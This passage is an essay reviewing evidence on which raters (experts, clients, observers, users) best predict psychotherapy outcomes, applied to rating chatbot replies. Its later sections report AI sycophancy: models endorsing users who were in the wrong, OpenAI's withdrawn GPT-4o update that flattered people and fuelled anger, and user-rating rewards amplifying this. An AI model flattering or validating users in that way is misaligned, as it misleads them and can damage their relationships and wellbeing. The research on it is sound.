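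Ratings of "integrity" predicted outcomes better. These ratings combine adherence and competence, and sometimes also cover whether the therapist avoided techniques from other therapies. They correlated with outcomes at 0.15 in ordinary analyses and 0.23 in analyses that grouped clients by therapist. The first figure comes from four samples and the second from three, and researchers defined integrity differently across studies.

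Defenders of expert ratings can argue that the studies make the raters look worse than they are. Raters disagree, which weakens any correlation. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence*, covered therapy for children and adolescents and accepted studies whose raters reached an ICC of about 0.60, according to *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (2025). If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and the outcome questionnaire 0.8, the attenuation formula turns an observed 0.17 into

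0.17 / √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.25

The same correction raises Webb and colleagues' 0.07 to 0.10. Noise therefore hides part of the link, but not a strong one.

Raters also heard only about 32% of each treatment's sessions on average, and many of the studies were clinical trials, where therapists differ less. Power and colleagues suspect that competence matters more in ordinary services, where it varies more. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* provides a small test of this idea, with a negative result. Patients, therapists and observers each rated adherence, and the only two significant links with outcome were negligible (d = 0.03). Observers' ratings of competence did not predict outcomes.

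The results behind the average also differ between treatments. Power and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of seven CBT studies in which competence correlated with outcome at 0.24, and at 0.38 when the outcome was depression. In their own data, the correlation was strongest for cognitive therapy and for anxiety disorders, but negative for addiction treatment. CBT therapists carry out specific procedures, and experts may find it easier to judge whether a procedure was done well. However, few studies covered each condition, and particular therapies were often used for particular problems.

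Experts may also be better at recognising very good and very bad therapy than at ranking what falls between. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* (2024) cites a study by Branson and colleagues in which competence had no steady relationship with outcome, but the most competent 10% of therapists had the best results and the least competent 10% the worst. Clinicians rating AI responses also agree most about the best and worst ones. If their ratings are also most accurate there, expert labels would be more useful for rejecting terrible responses than for choosing between two decent ones.

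### Clients, observers and therapists

Researchers have also asked clients and therapists to rate the same qualities that observers rate. The best comparison is for empathy. Elliott and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis, which covered 82 samples and 6,138 clients, found a correlation of 0.28 between therapists' empathy and clients' outcomes. Their 2011 version found correlations of 0.32 when clients rated empathy, 0.25 when outside observers did and 0.20 when therapists rated themselves. The difference between the client and observer correlations was not statistically significant.

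Just five samples in the 2011 analysis measured how accurately therapists identified what a client was thinking or feeling. This accuracy correlated with outcome at only 0.08. Whether the client feels understood seems to matter more than whether the therapist guesses correctly.

The other heavily studied quality is the therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the aims and methods of therapy. *Psychotherapy Works* (2024) reports that a 2018 meta-analysis by Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome, across 295 studies and more than 30,000 treatments. Researchers usually measured the alliance only once per treatment. Bentham (2021), in *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and the relation to psychotherapy outcome*, pooled 25 studies of dropout and found that clients with a weaker alliance were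 more likely to leave early (d = 0.44). The size of this link did not detectably depend on who rated the alliance.

The table converts these correlations into the percentage of client pairs in which the client with the higher rating does better. Random guessing would be right for 50% of pairs.

| Who rated what | Correlation with outcome | Higher-rated client does better |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, adherence (Power and colleagues) | 0.06 | 52% |
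| Experts, competence (Webb and colleagues) | 0.07 | 52% |
| Experts, competence (Power and colleagues) | 0.17 | 55% |
| Therapists, their own empathy | 0.20 | 56% |
| Observers, empathy | 0.25 | 58% |
| All raters, alliance | 0.28 | 59% |
| Clients, empathy | 0.32 | 60% |

Clients' ratings predict outcome best, but the differences between rows partly reflect what people rated. Observers' ratings of empathy predicted outcome better than experts' ratings of competence, even though both groups were outsiders working from recordings. A developer might therefore gain more by improving the question raters answer than by hiring different raters.

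Clients' ratings don't always predict outcomes. In *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* (2025), a study of CBT, patients' and therapists' ratings of the alliance did not predict how many interpersonal problems patients had after treatment, and neither did expert ratings of therapists' competence. Therapists' ratings of how patients behaved in sessions did predict this. Therapists may have noticed which patients were easy to work with, and those patients may have been likely to do well anyway.

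### Clients who are already getting better

One objection to counting clients as the best raters is that their improvement may cause their high ratings. Someone who feels better after four sessions will probably think well of their therapist. Kadur, Lüdemann and Andreas (2020), in *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, cite research showing that earlier improvement can account for good alliance scores.

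How much this matters depends on how strongly early improvement affects the rating. Suppose early improvement correlates at 0.5 with the final outcome and at 0.4 with the client's rating, both invented figures. The correlation that remains between rating and outcome among clients with the same early improvement is

(0.28 − 0.4 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.4²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0.10

If early improvement correlates with the rating at only 0.2, the correlation between rating and outcome is still 0.21 after accounting for that improvement. A study can test the objection that early improvement explains the link by measuring symptoms before the rating and looking only at later change. Barber and colleagues did this in 2000 and found that the alliance still predicted outcome after accounting for earlier improvement.

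Another test compares differences between therapists with differences among one therapist's clients. Kadur and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Baldwin, Wampold and Imel, which found that therapists who formed stronger alliances on average got better results, but that differences in alliance among one therapist's clients did not predict who improved. This counts against clients' gratitude as the full explanation, because gratitude should also link alliance to outcome among clients of the same therapist. *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* (Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) examined the therapist's contribution across 152 studies, using the number of clients per therapist as an index. This index still affected the size of the alliance–outcome correlation after adjustment for who had rated the alliance and the outcome.

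Gratitude is therefore unlikely to explain the whole correlation, though a therapist whose clients happen to improve early will also get a higher average rating. An average over many clients seems to measure something about the therapist that helps people, while a single client's rating mostly reflects that client. This suggests that users' ratings of chatbots might be more informative for comparing two models than for comparing two replies.

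Clients' scores also have an advantage unrelated to judgment, because the same person usually fills in both the rating and the symptom questionnaire. A client who tends to answer cheerfully will rate the therapist highly and report fewer symptoms. Observers' ratings don't have this advantage, so their 0.25 for empathy is more impressive than it looks beside the clients' 0.32.

### Eight difficult clips

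In an ordinary session, the client affects how good the therapist looks. A talkative, motivated client gives the therapist more chances to respond well than an angry one does. The Facilitative Interpersonal Skills task removes this problem by showing every therapist the same clients on video, much as two chatbots can respond to the same prompt.

For *Therapist Effects* (2009), Anderson, Ogles and colleagues hired actors to re-enact difficult moments from real therapy. One client is angry and says "You can't help me." Another is withdrawn and doesn't know what to talk about, a third defers to the therapist on everything, and a fourth is controlling and blames other people. The therapist watches two short clips of each client and replies aloud as soon as each one stops, without practising.

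Two licensed clinicians with doctorates scored the recorded replies from 1 to 5 on ten items, including warmth, empathy, persuasiveness, hopefulness and verbal fluency. One of them had written the scoring manual. They practised together for two days and reached a reliability of at least 0.70 on every item. They did not know who the therapists were or how their clients had done.

The therapists were 25 staff and trainees at a university counselling centre who had treated 1,141 clients. Before each session, clients filled in a 45-item questionnaire on their distress, and their scores improved by about one point per session on average. Clients of therapists with higher task scores improved faster. The therapists' own ratings of their social skills did not predict their clients' improvement, so a developer can't find good helpers just by asking people to rate their own social skills.

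After Anderson and colleagues excluded one therapist with exceptionally poor results, therapists' task scores correlated at 0.47 with their clients' rate of improvement. With 24 therapists, the confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.73.

The 0.47 also can't go straight into the table above, because it compares therapists' averages, and most of the variation in outcomes lies between clients. To convert it, we multiply by the square root of the therapist effect. If that is 5%, the correlation with an individual client's outcome is

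0.47 × √0.05 = 0.11

Even a perfect measure of therapists could reach a correlation of only √0.05, or 0.22, and the task reaches about half of that maximum. Over nine sessions, clients improved by 8.6 points on average, and clients of a therapist one standard deviation above the mean on the task would improve by about 2.4 points more than clients of a therapist one standard deviation below it. This difference is modest for one client, but it could matter a great deal for a chatbot that talks to millions of people.

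The weakest part of the 2009 study is its timing. About 77% of the client data came from before the therapists did the task, so earlier success with clients could have made some therapists more confident and therefore better at it.

### Predicting outcomes in advance

Two later studies gave people the task before they met their clients. *A prospective study of therapist facilitative interpersonal skills* (McClintock, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) tested 44 clinical psychology trainees in the first weeks of their course, and trained coders scored their answers. The trainees began treating clients more than a year later, and those who had scored higher got better results. The difference appeared in treatments of up to about eight sessions, but not in the small number that went beyond 16. Short treatments are closer to how people use chatbots, so this limit may not be a problem for using the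 method here.

*Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status* (Anderson, Crowley and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial with 23 doctoral students as helpers. Eleven were studying clinical psychology and had at least two years of training, while the other twelve came from subjects such as biology, chemistry and history. The clients were 45 undergraduates who met the criteria for a psychological disorder but had not been looking for treatment. Each was randomly assigned to a type of helper for seven sessions, and another 20 students got no help.

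Clients of the highly skilled helpers improved more than clients of the less skilled ones, and skill accounted for about 14% of the variance in change. Clinical training made no detectable difference. Clients of less skilled helpers did better than the untreated students on only two of seven measures. They were also more likely to drop out; six did, compared with one client of a highly skilled helper.

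Three features of the trial weaken its apparently strong evidence that skill matters more than a qualification. Anderson and colleagues first chose helpers who scored in the top or bottom quarter on a questionnaire about their own social skills, then used the coders' ratings (ICC 0.80) to confirm who belonged in the skilled group. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of what the coders heard from the effect of what the helpers reported about themselves. Comparing extremes also makes the effect look larger than it would be across all applicants. With 23 helpers and 45 clients, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit of training.

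Coders usually agree well. *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which ICCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, apart from two at 0.61 and 0.69. Coders don't have to be clinicians to reach agreement. Those in *Integrating exploration and prediction in computational psychotherapy science* (2024) were a doctoral-level researcher, two graduate students and an undergraduate, who trained weekly for two months. But the coders in the 2009 study and the trial were licensed clinicians. Much of the evidence linking scores to outcomes therefore comes from clinicians who had also learned a narrow scheme. None of these studies tested whether clinicians' scores predict outcomes better than non-clinicians' scores do.

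### The same scheme in real sessions

The scheme did not predict outcomes when coders applied it to real therapy. Bentham and another trainee psychologist scored 59 recorded sessions from an English trial of CBT and person-centred therapy for depression. They chose sessions after which the client was doing worse than expected, because these were likely to contain difficult moments like those in the clips. Their agreement (ICC) was 0.79 on the eight sessions they both scored. The therapist's score did not predict the client's depression or general distress twelve months after the client entered the trial.

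Bentham also describes a 2011 study by Uhlin, who scored 45 sessions with a version of the same scheme. Higher scores were associated with a better alliance but not with better outcomes.

Neither study was large enough to rule out a modest effect. Bentham calculated that detecting a medium-sized effect would take 84 clients. One session is also a small sample of a treatment that averaged 15 sessions, and choosing only sessions that had gone badly may have left little variation. Still, these studies resemble the rating of chatbot responses more closely than the video task does, because the coders judged words that a particular client had heard.

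Bentham found that clients with moderate depression did better when the therapist scored high, but clients with severe depression did worse. This might explain the failure, though the analysis was exploratory and the groups were small, so the pattern may well be due to chance. If the pattern is real, a rater can't judge a warm, hopeful response without knowing how severe the person's depression is. A severely depressed person may hear hopefulness as a sign that the helper has not understood.

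### Counting what therapists say

Some researchers record what kind of statement the therapist made, such as a question or a piece of advice, without judging whether it was good. They then check which kinds are associated with improvement in the client.

Kadur and colleagues found only ten transcript-based studies that compared therapists' statements with patients' outcomes, covering 121 patients in total. The studies used 12 different coding schemes, and no two research teams used the same one. Supportive and exploratory statements tended to go along with improvement, and controlling or challenging statements with poor results. Interpretations, in which the therapist suggests a hidden meaning, were linked to better outcomes in one study and worse outcomes in another.

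The largest correlations came from the smallest studies. Asking questions and reflecting feelings correlated with outcome at around 0.8 in a study of six patients, and open questions at 0.65 in a study of eight. In a study of 40 patients, directive statements correlated with improvement at 0.17 and supportive ones at 0.14. Small studies are more likely to produce extreme figures by chance, so the lower figures are more believable. These correlations also don't help us choose a reply to the person who has stopped answering their friends' calls, because asking what goes through their mind is exploratory, suggesting they text a friend is directive, and both kinds of statement have some support.

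Text-based services can provide far more data. Ewbank and colleagues' *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning* (2020) covered 17,572 patients who had CBT by typed conversation. A language model sorted the therapists' messages by their role in the therapy. Patients were more likely to improve if their therapists used more techniques for changing thoughts and behaviour (odds ratio 1.11), and less likely to improve if their conversations included more talk unrelated to therapy (odds ratio 0.89). An odds ratio of 1.11 would raise a 50% chance of improvement to about 53%.

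This is the strongest sign here that the content of written messages is related to later outcomes, and finding it didn't require anyone to judge the messages' quality. It also fits the earlier suggestion that raters should score features separately, with the weights based on outcomes. But the study only observed what therapists chose to write, and their choices depended on how the patient was doing.

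### Therapists adapt to clients who are struggling

A therapist who sees a client getting worse will usually change approach. In a study of 24 patients that Kadur and colleagues describe, therapists were more supportive in sessions with a weak alliance than in sessions with a strong one. A simple count of supportive statements would then link support to weak alliances, even if the support was helping to repair them.

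The effect can be large enough to reverse a finding. In this invented example, reassurance improves every client's score by one point, but therapists give it mostly to clients who are doing badly.

| Clients | Number reassured | Their improvement | Number not reassured | Their improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing well | 20 | 9 points | 80 | 8 points |
| Doing badly | 80 | 3 points | 20 | 2 points |
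| All | 100 | 4.2 points | 100 | 6.8 points |

Overall, reassured clients improve by 2.6 points less than the others, so a developer who trained a chatbot on these totals would teach it to withhold reassurance, even though reassurance helps. Adjusting for how clients were doing would correct this error in the table. In real therapy, the therapist may be reacting to a tone of voice or a missed appointment that nobody recorded, and that can't be adjusted for.

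The same problem can make expert raters look more accurate than they are. Sessions with a cooperative client run smoothly, which makes the therapist sound competent, but the client was likely to improve anyway. Part of the 0.17 for competence may come from this. Preference labels avoid the problem because both responses answer the same message, but it returns when a developer checks the labels against outcomes without having assigned the responses at random.

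### How the raters compare

The evidence is strongest for coders who are trained in a narrow scheme and apply it to therapists' answers to the same prompts. These coders agree well with one another, and their scores predicted the results of treatments that had not yet begun. However, the effects on individual clients are small, and the three studies that support this approach share a lead researcher or a team member. The null results from real sessions also suggest that the coders were measuring a lasting quality of the therapist rather than the effect of particular words.

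Clients come next. Their ratings correlate most strongly with outcome, but early improvement and a tendency to answer positively inflate them, and they work best when averaged over many people. Outside observers' ratings of empathy predict outcome almost as well and have fewer of these problems. Therapists' ratings of their own empathy predict it somewhat less well.

Of the groups researchers have tested, experts who judge overall competence have the weakest record of predicting clients' outcomes, even though their task most resembles asking a clinician which response is better. The comparison isn't quite fair to them, since no study had the same people rate the same sessions in all these ways. Crowdworkers and AI judges can't be ranked because none of these studies compared their ratings with clients' outcomes.

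### From a spoken session to a written reply

Coders in the video task mark therapists down for long pauses and a flat tone of voice, neither of which exists in text. *Automatic rating of therapist facilitative interpersonal skills in text* (Zech, Steele and colleagues, 2022) used a written version of the task for therapists on Talkspace, a service where clients and therapists exchange messages. This version replaces verbal fluency with "medium sensitivity", which covers things such as punctuation and emojis. It also replaces emotional expression with the ability to engage the client's emotions in writing.

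Four graduate-level coders, who had reached an ICC of 0.92 in training, scored 978 therapists' replies. Zech and colleagues then trained a language model to predict the scores from the text. It explained 59% of the variance in the overall score, with an average error of 0.13 points on the five-point scale. Because the therapists' scores varied little (standard deviation 0.31), predicting the average score for everyone would have produced an error of only about 0.25. The model's predictions were most accurate for the ability to work jointly with the client and much less accurate for hopefulness and medium sensitivity.

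This written task is the closest match to labelling a chatbot's replies, but Zech and colleagues tested the model only against the coders' scores. The evidence that scores predict outcomes comes from the spoken version, and it may not carry over to the written one, which has no voice and uses changed items.

A score in either version also summarises a therapist's answers to eight different prompts, whereas a preference label concerns one. Suppose the average over eight answers measures a therapist's skill with a reliability of 0.80. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards gives the reliability of a single answer:

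0.80 / (8 − 7 × 0.80) = 0.33

This is a bigger problem for the individual pairs on which a reward model trains than for comparisons of whole models.

A therapist who finds a warm, persuasive answer to an angry client within seconds probably has an ability that will also help in the next session, when the client says something else. A chatbot trained to write high-scoring answers can reproduce the wording without that ability. Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Trait Empathy and State‐Level Emotion* that people who did well on difficult clips also did well on easy ones, which suggests that the task measures a general skill in humans. This finding doesn't show whether good answers to test prompts are an equally good sign of how a chatbot handles the rest of a conversation.

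*The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* (2026) notes that the scheme also doesn't cover working out what is causing a client's problems or adapting to their culture. A reply to the person who has stopped answering calls could be warm, hopeful and persuasive but miss that they are afraid of one particular friend. A therapist who made that mistake would probably notice it from the client's next sentence and change course. Someone rating the recording would probably notice it too, but a rater who sees only the message and the reply doesn't have the client's response to go on.

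## What users approve of and what helps them later

Users know how a reply made them feel, which an outside rater can only guess. If the person who has stopped answering their friends' calls is afraid of one friend in particular, they will notice at once when a reply misses this. Unlike Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, they don't have to imagine a patient.

### The case for users as raters

Users are also the people the response is supposed to help, which gives them a claim to judge it that no expert has. Professionals have a mixed record of deciding what counts as good support. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A panel of psychiatrists in 1970 might have agreed closely about how to answer a gay teenager, and the teenager would have had good reason to reject their labels.

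Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use Claude. They draw on the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who wanted therapy to restore people's ability to sense and act on their own values. They argue that an AI that substitutes its judgment for the user's risks disempowering them, even when the intention is good. Some evidence also favours users' judgment, since clients' ratings of their therapist's empathy predicted outcomes slightly better than observers' ratings did.

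Someone in acute distress may be unable to compare two responses. People who have lived through a similar illness, or peer supporters, who draw on their own recovery to help others, might do it better. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, participants who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse described what had happened to them, then judged how accurately GPT-4 and Claude had captured their experience and whether the tone and suggestions were empathetic and relevant. These raters can catch a misreading that a clinician would have no way of noticing, but they can't easily tell whether the suggestions would have worked.

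*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) had users compare answers from language models with answers from therapists. Users with more than ten years of therapy rated Llama's answers more positively, so long experience as a client does not seem to make people suspicious of AI. Users had trouble telling the two kinds of answer apart, and even those who could tell rated the models' answers higher.

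Patients were more reserved about the chatbots they already used. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* collected ratings from 185 people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, on scales where scores above 50 were positive. On average, they rated the chatbots 72 for being understandable but only 50 for being trustworthy. On whether they felt emotionally understood, one group gave high scores and another gave low ones. Ratings on the scales correlated at 0.55 to 0.73, so the patients, like Kumar's communication experts, may have been scoring one overall impression.

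Developers can find raters like these easily. For *A Conditional Companion* (2026), researchers used an online recruitment site to find 20 people who reported a mental health diagnosis and had used language models for support, then interviewed them about how the models compared with counsellors. But none of these four studies used peer supporters as raters, and none had clinicians and people with lived experience score the same AI responses. Researchers could run that comparison cheaply. Until they do, we can't tell whether the two groups would choose differently or which would choose better.

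### Agreement and apology

People can know their own situation well and still judge it unfairly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI takes the user's side in a quarrel. They defined sycophancy as excessive agreement, flattery or validation, and first measured how common it is using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had decided that the writer of every post was in the wrong, but eleven AI models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average.

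Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from that forum and read a response that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with one of two versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint with the same title).

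The table gives the estimated effect of the approving version, compared with the disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

| Participants' answers | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
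| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the approving AI more. They trusted responses less when told that an AI had written them, but the responses shifted their judgment just as much. A friendlier tone didn't change how much the responses swayed them either.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a neutral chatbot is a weakness of their design. Some of the gap may come from the disapproving chatbot, which told people that they had behaved unacceptably whatever they had done. The live experiment also used ambiguous conflicts, so some participants presumably had nothing to apologise for. Most of the measures are of intentions. The closest to a measure of behaviour is a message that participants were asked to write to the other person in the conflict, but did not have to send. They apologised or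 admitted fault 75% of the time after disapproval and 50% of the time after approval.

These problems matter less for deciding who should rate responses. In the live experiment, the AI was randomly assigned to approve or disapprove, so its verdict was no evidence of who had been at fault. Participants still rated the approving version higher in quality, which means their ratings partly measured whether the AI agreed with them.

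The effect on ratings is modest. The 0.46-point difference in the live experiment is about a third of a standard deviation, estimated from the confidence interval. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the approving chatbot would be higher than one of the disapproving chatbot about 59% of the time. If approving responses were consistently preferred at that rate, the Bradley–Terry formula would give them a score about 0.37 higher. But training can still make the chatbot approve much more than 59% of the time, unless another part of the reward penalises approval.

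Users have some resistance to bad advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that was poorly justified. An AI that used good arguments to flatter people would be harder to resist.

### Advice that people follow

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether acting on an AI's advice leaves people better off. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to nine groups. Eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Its instructions about safety and how practical to be varied across these groups, and in some it had personal information about the participant. The ninth group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

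By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People were not much more careful when more was at stake, and 62% of those who called their problem very severe followed the advice.

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to where each had started. Two to three weeks later, the difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so talking through a problem had done no more lasting good than talking about a hobby. People who followed advice felt better than people who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group. People who act on suggestions may have been doing better anyway.

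The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether both conversations helped or neither did. It also tested only one session, in a general population, with a filter that removed harmful advice. Still, it is a reason not to treat adherence as success, as a developer might reasonably do after seeing three-quarters of users take the chatbot's advice.

The immediate drop in well-being also shows that early measures can mislead in either direction. Talking about an illness or a failing relationship is less pleasant than talking about gardening. A developer who rewarded the conversations that left people happiest at the end would have steered the chatbot away from personal problems, even though the groups had similar well-being a few weeks later.

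### A month with a warmer AI

One conversation may be too short to show much. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one Llama model by adding or subtracting a steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal activity that turns a trait up or down. The trait was relationship-seeking, which meant joking, expressing simulated emotions, claiming personal experiences, and showing interest in the user as a friend would. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either personal matters or politics.

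The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the versions that avoided relationships. Differences are in points out of 100 except where marked.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Wants AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
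| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The relationship-seeking versions lost much of their appeal as people got used to them, while the relationship-avoiding versions became more appealing. A developer who collected ratings only in the first session would have overestimated how much users would later like the relationship-seeking versions. Yet attachment to those versions kept growing. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and this pattern was more common with relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person would show it for every 11 who had personal conversations with a relationship-seeking AI instead of political ones with a relationship-avoiding AI. This pattern is a statistical profile, not a diagnosis of addiction.

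People who discussed personal matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, those who discussed politics had improved, while those who discussed personal matters had stayed about the same. This comparison is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, but it suggests that the personal conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

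Users' ratings also depended on the question. Users found the warm versions more engaging and likeable but no more helpful, so a developer who asked only about helpfulness would have had no reason to prefer them. Asking only about helpfulness is an easy improvement, but it may not work everywhere, since agreement swayed Cheng and colleagues' participants even when they were asked about quality.

### The GPT-4o update

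OpenAI ran into this problem in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and four days later it began withdrawing the update completely. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also describes it "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

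The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, including changes to memory, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

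Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on the standard behaviour tests, though none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI chose to go with the users rather than the experts, and later called this "the wrong call".

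These testers were experienced model designers, not clinicians, and several were more worried about tone than about sycophancy, so the episode does not clearly favour expert judgment. Users also helped to expose the problem, as OpenAI concluded that something was wrong only after watching usage and feedback for two days after the release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

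Experts can like a sycophantic model too. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared advice from language models with the most upvoted advice on Reddit and ranked the models' advice higher. They also preferred GPT-4o to the later GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. They apparently noticed the flattery when asked about it, but still rated the more flattering model as warmer and more effective. Replacing users with experts would not have solved OpenAI's problem unless the experts were also asked about sycophancy.

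### Relief now, benefit later

A person who thinks their friends call only out of pity would feel immediate relief if told, "You deserve better friends than that." A suggestion to text one friend tonight would bring immediate dread but, if the friend answers, company by the weekend. Someone who rates the two replies straight away has felt the relief and the dread but not yet had the company, so they could honestly choose the reply that leaves them lonelier.

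They may also not notice that the first reply is endorsing them. Lay raters often missed endorsement in other people's conversations, and it is probably harder to spot when the AI is endorsing your own version of events. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider their point of view, so the user gets fewer reminders that there is another side. Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that "AI makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people", and added that this friction can be good for relationships.

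Some harms don't show up in any single label. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, give the example of someone who keeps asking an AI whether a person they like is losing interest. "They're probably just busy" is a good answer once. If the AI gives it every few days for two months, it may delay an honest look at the relationship, but a rater who saw only one exchange would have no reason to object. If the user later regrets the two months, the developer has to work out which of the many messages to blame.

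Rewarding discomfort would be no better, because most things that hurt aren't therapeutic. Cruel or badly timed replies hurt too. Labellers have to distinguish useful discomfort from discomfort that doesn't help, though users may feel much the same at the end of the turn in either case.

### A mode that challenges people, and the charge of paternalism

Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies offer at least one widely available mode that aims at long-term well-being. The ordinary chatbot would stay as it is for work such as coding or summarising, where people can judge a result immediately. Users who opted in to the new mode would choose whether the AI acted as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the AI disagreed, it would briefly explain why, using the user's stated goals or the evidence, and the user could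 overrule it.

They describe three ways to train such a mode, from cheapest to most expensive. First, raters can score each reply for features that psychology links to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective or comforting them without endorsing their story. Researchers would still have to check that these features help. Second, a model could learn to predict how an unfinished conversation will turn out, and its predictions would provide a reward during the conversation. Third, developers could compare whole conversations and prefer those that end in clarity over those that end in regret. This is the most direct method, but it requires following people over time.

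The obvious objection is paternalism. Someone has to decide what well-being is, and a company that trains a chatbot to resist its users' wishes for their own good takes on a great deal of authority over them. The person who feels pitied may have thought hard about their friends and decided to drop them. A coach that keeps urging them to call those friends would then be imposing its makers' idea of a good social life.

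Anderson and colleagues reply that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback, and can switch it off. They admit that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and screen design still steer people, and they want companies to audit those choices. They could also have pointed out that chatbots trained on immediate approval already shape what people believe and do. Cheng and colleagues' experiments show this effect, which includes making users feel more in the right, and nobody asked those users whether they wanted it.

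Opting in helps most with the problem of consent. When calm, people often want to be held to something they will resent when upset, and choosing a coach in advance lets them act on that wish. Opting in works less well as protection, because someone who wants to hear that they deserve better friends is unlikely to turn on a mode that might disagree, and anyone who does turn it on can overrule it when the challenge would be most useful. The proposal is a position paper, so no trial shows how many people would choose the mode, keep it on, or benefit from it.

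Critics also say long-term measurement is too noisy and too intrusive. Anderson and colleagues accept that it is difficult, and ask for voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible. They would first use this data to evaluate models, and would use it for training only after researchers had validated it.

### Asking again a week later

The least paternalistic way to account for longer-term effects is to have users themselves rate responses later. After a week, for example, the user knows whether the friend replied. None of these studies trained a model on delayed ratings, or tested whether immediate or delayed ratings of the same responses better predicted how people fared. The indirect evidence is mixed.

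At follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" The answers were about the same for personal advice as for hobby advice, and by then the well-being scores showed no difference either. But a question that couldn't detect anything would have given the same result. In both groups, people who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, though this gap may have more to do with the people than with the advice.

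In Kirk and colleagues' month of ratings, the warm versions' lead shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that waiting corrects only part of the error. Some delayed questions would make the error worse. Asking users a month later whether they would miss the AI, or wanted more of it, would have rewarded the versions they had become attached to.

The best evidence on regret comes from Sharma and colleagues, who used AI classifiers to analyse more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got more approval than average. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, often to a partner or relative, then come back upset, saying things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Approval was well below average in conversations where users had acted against their own values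 in this way, which suggests that ratings are much more useful once people have seen the consequences.

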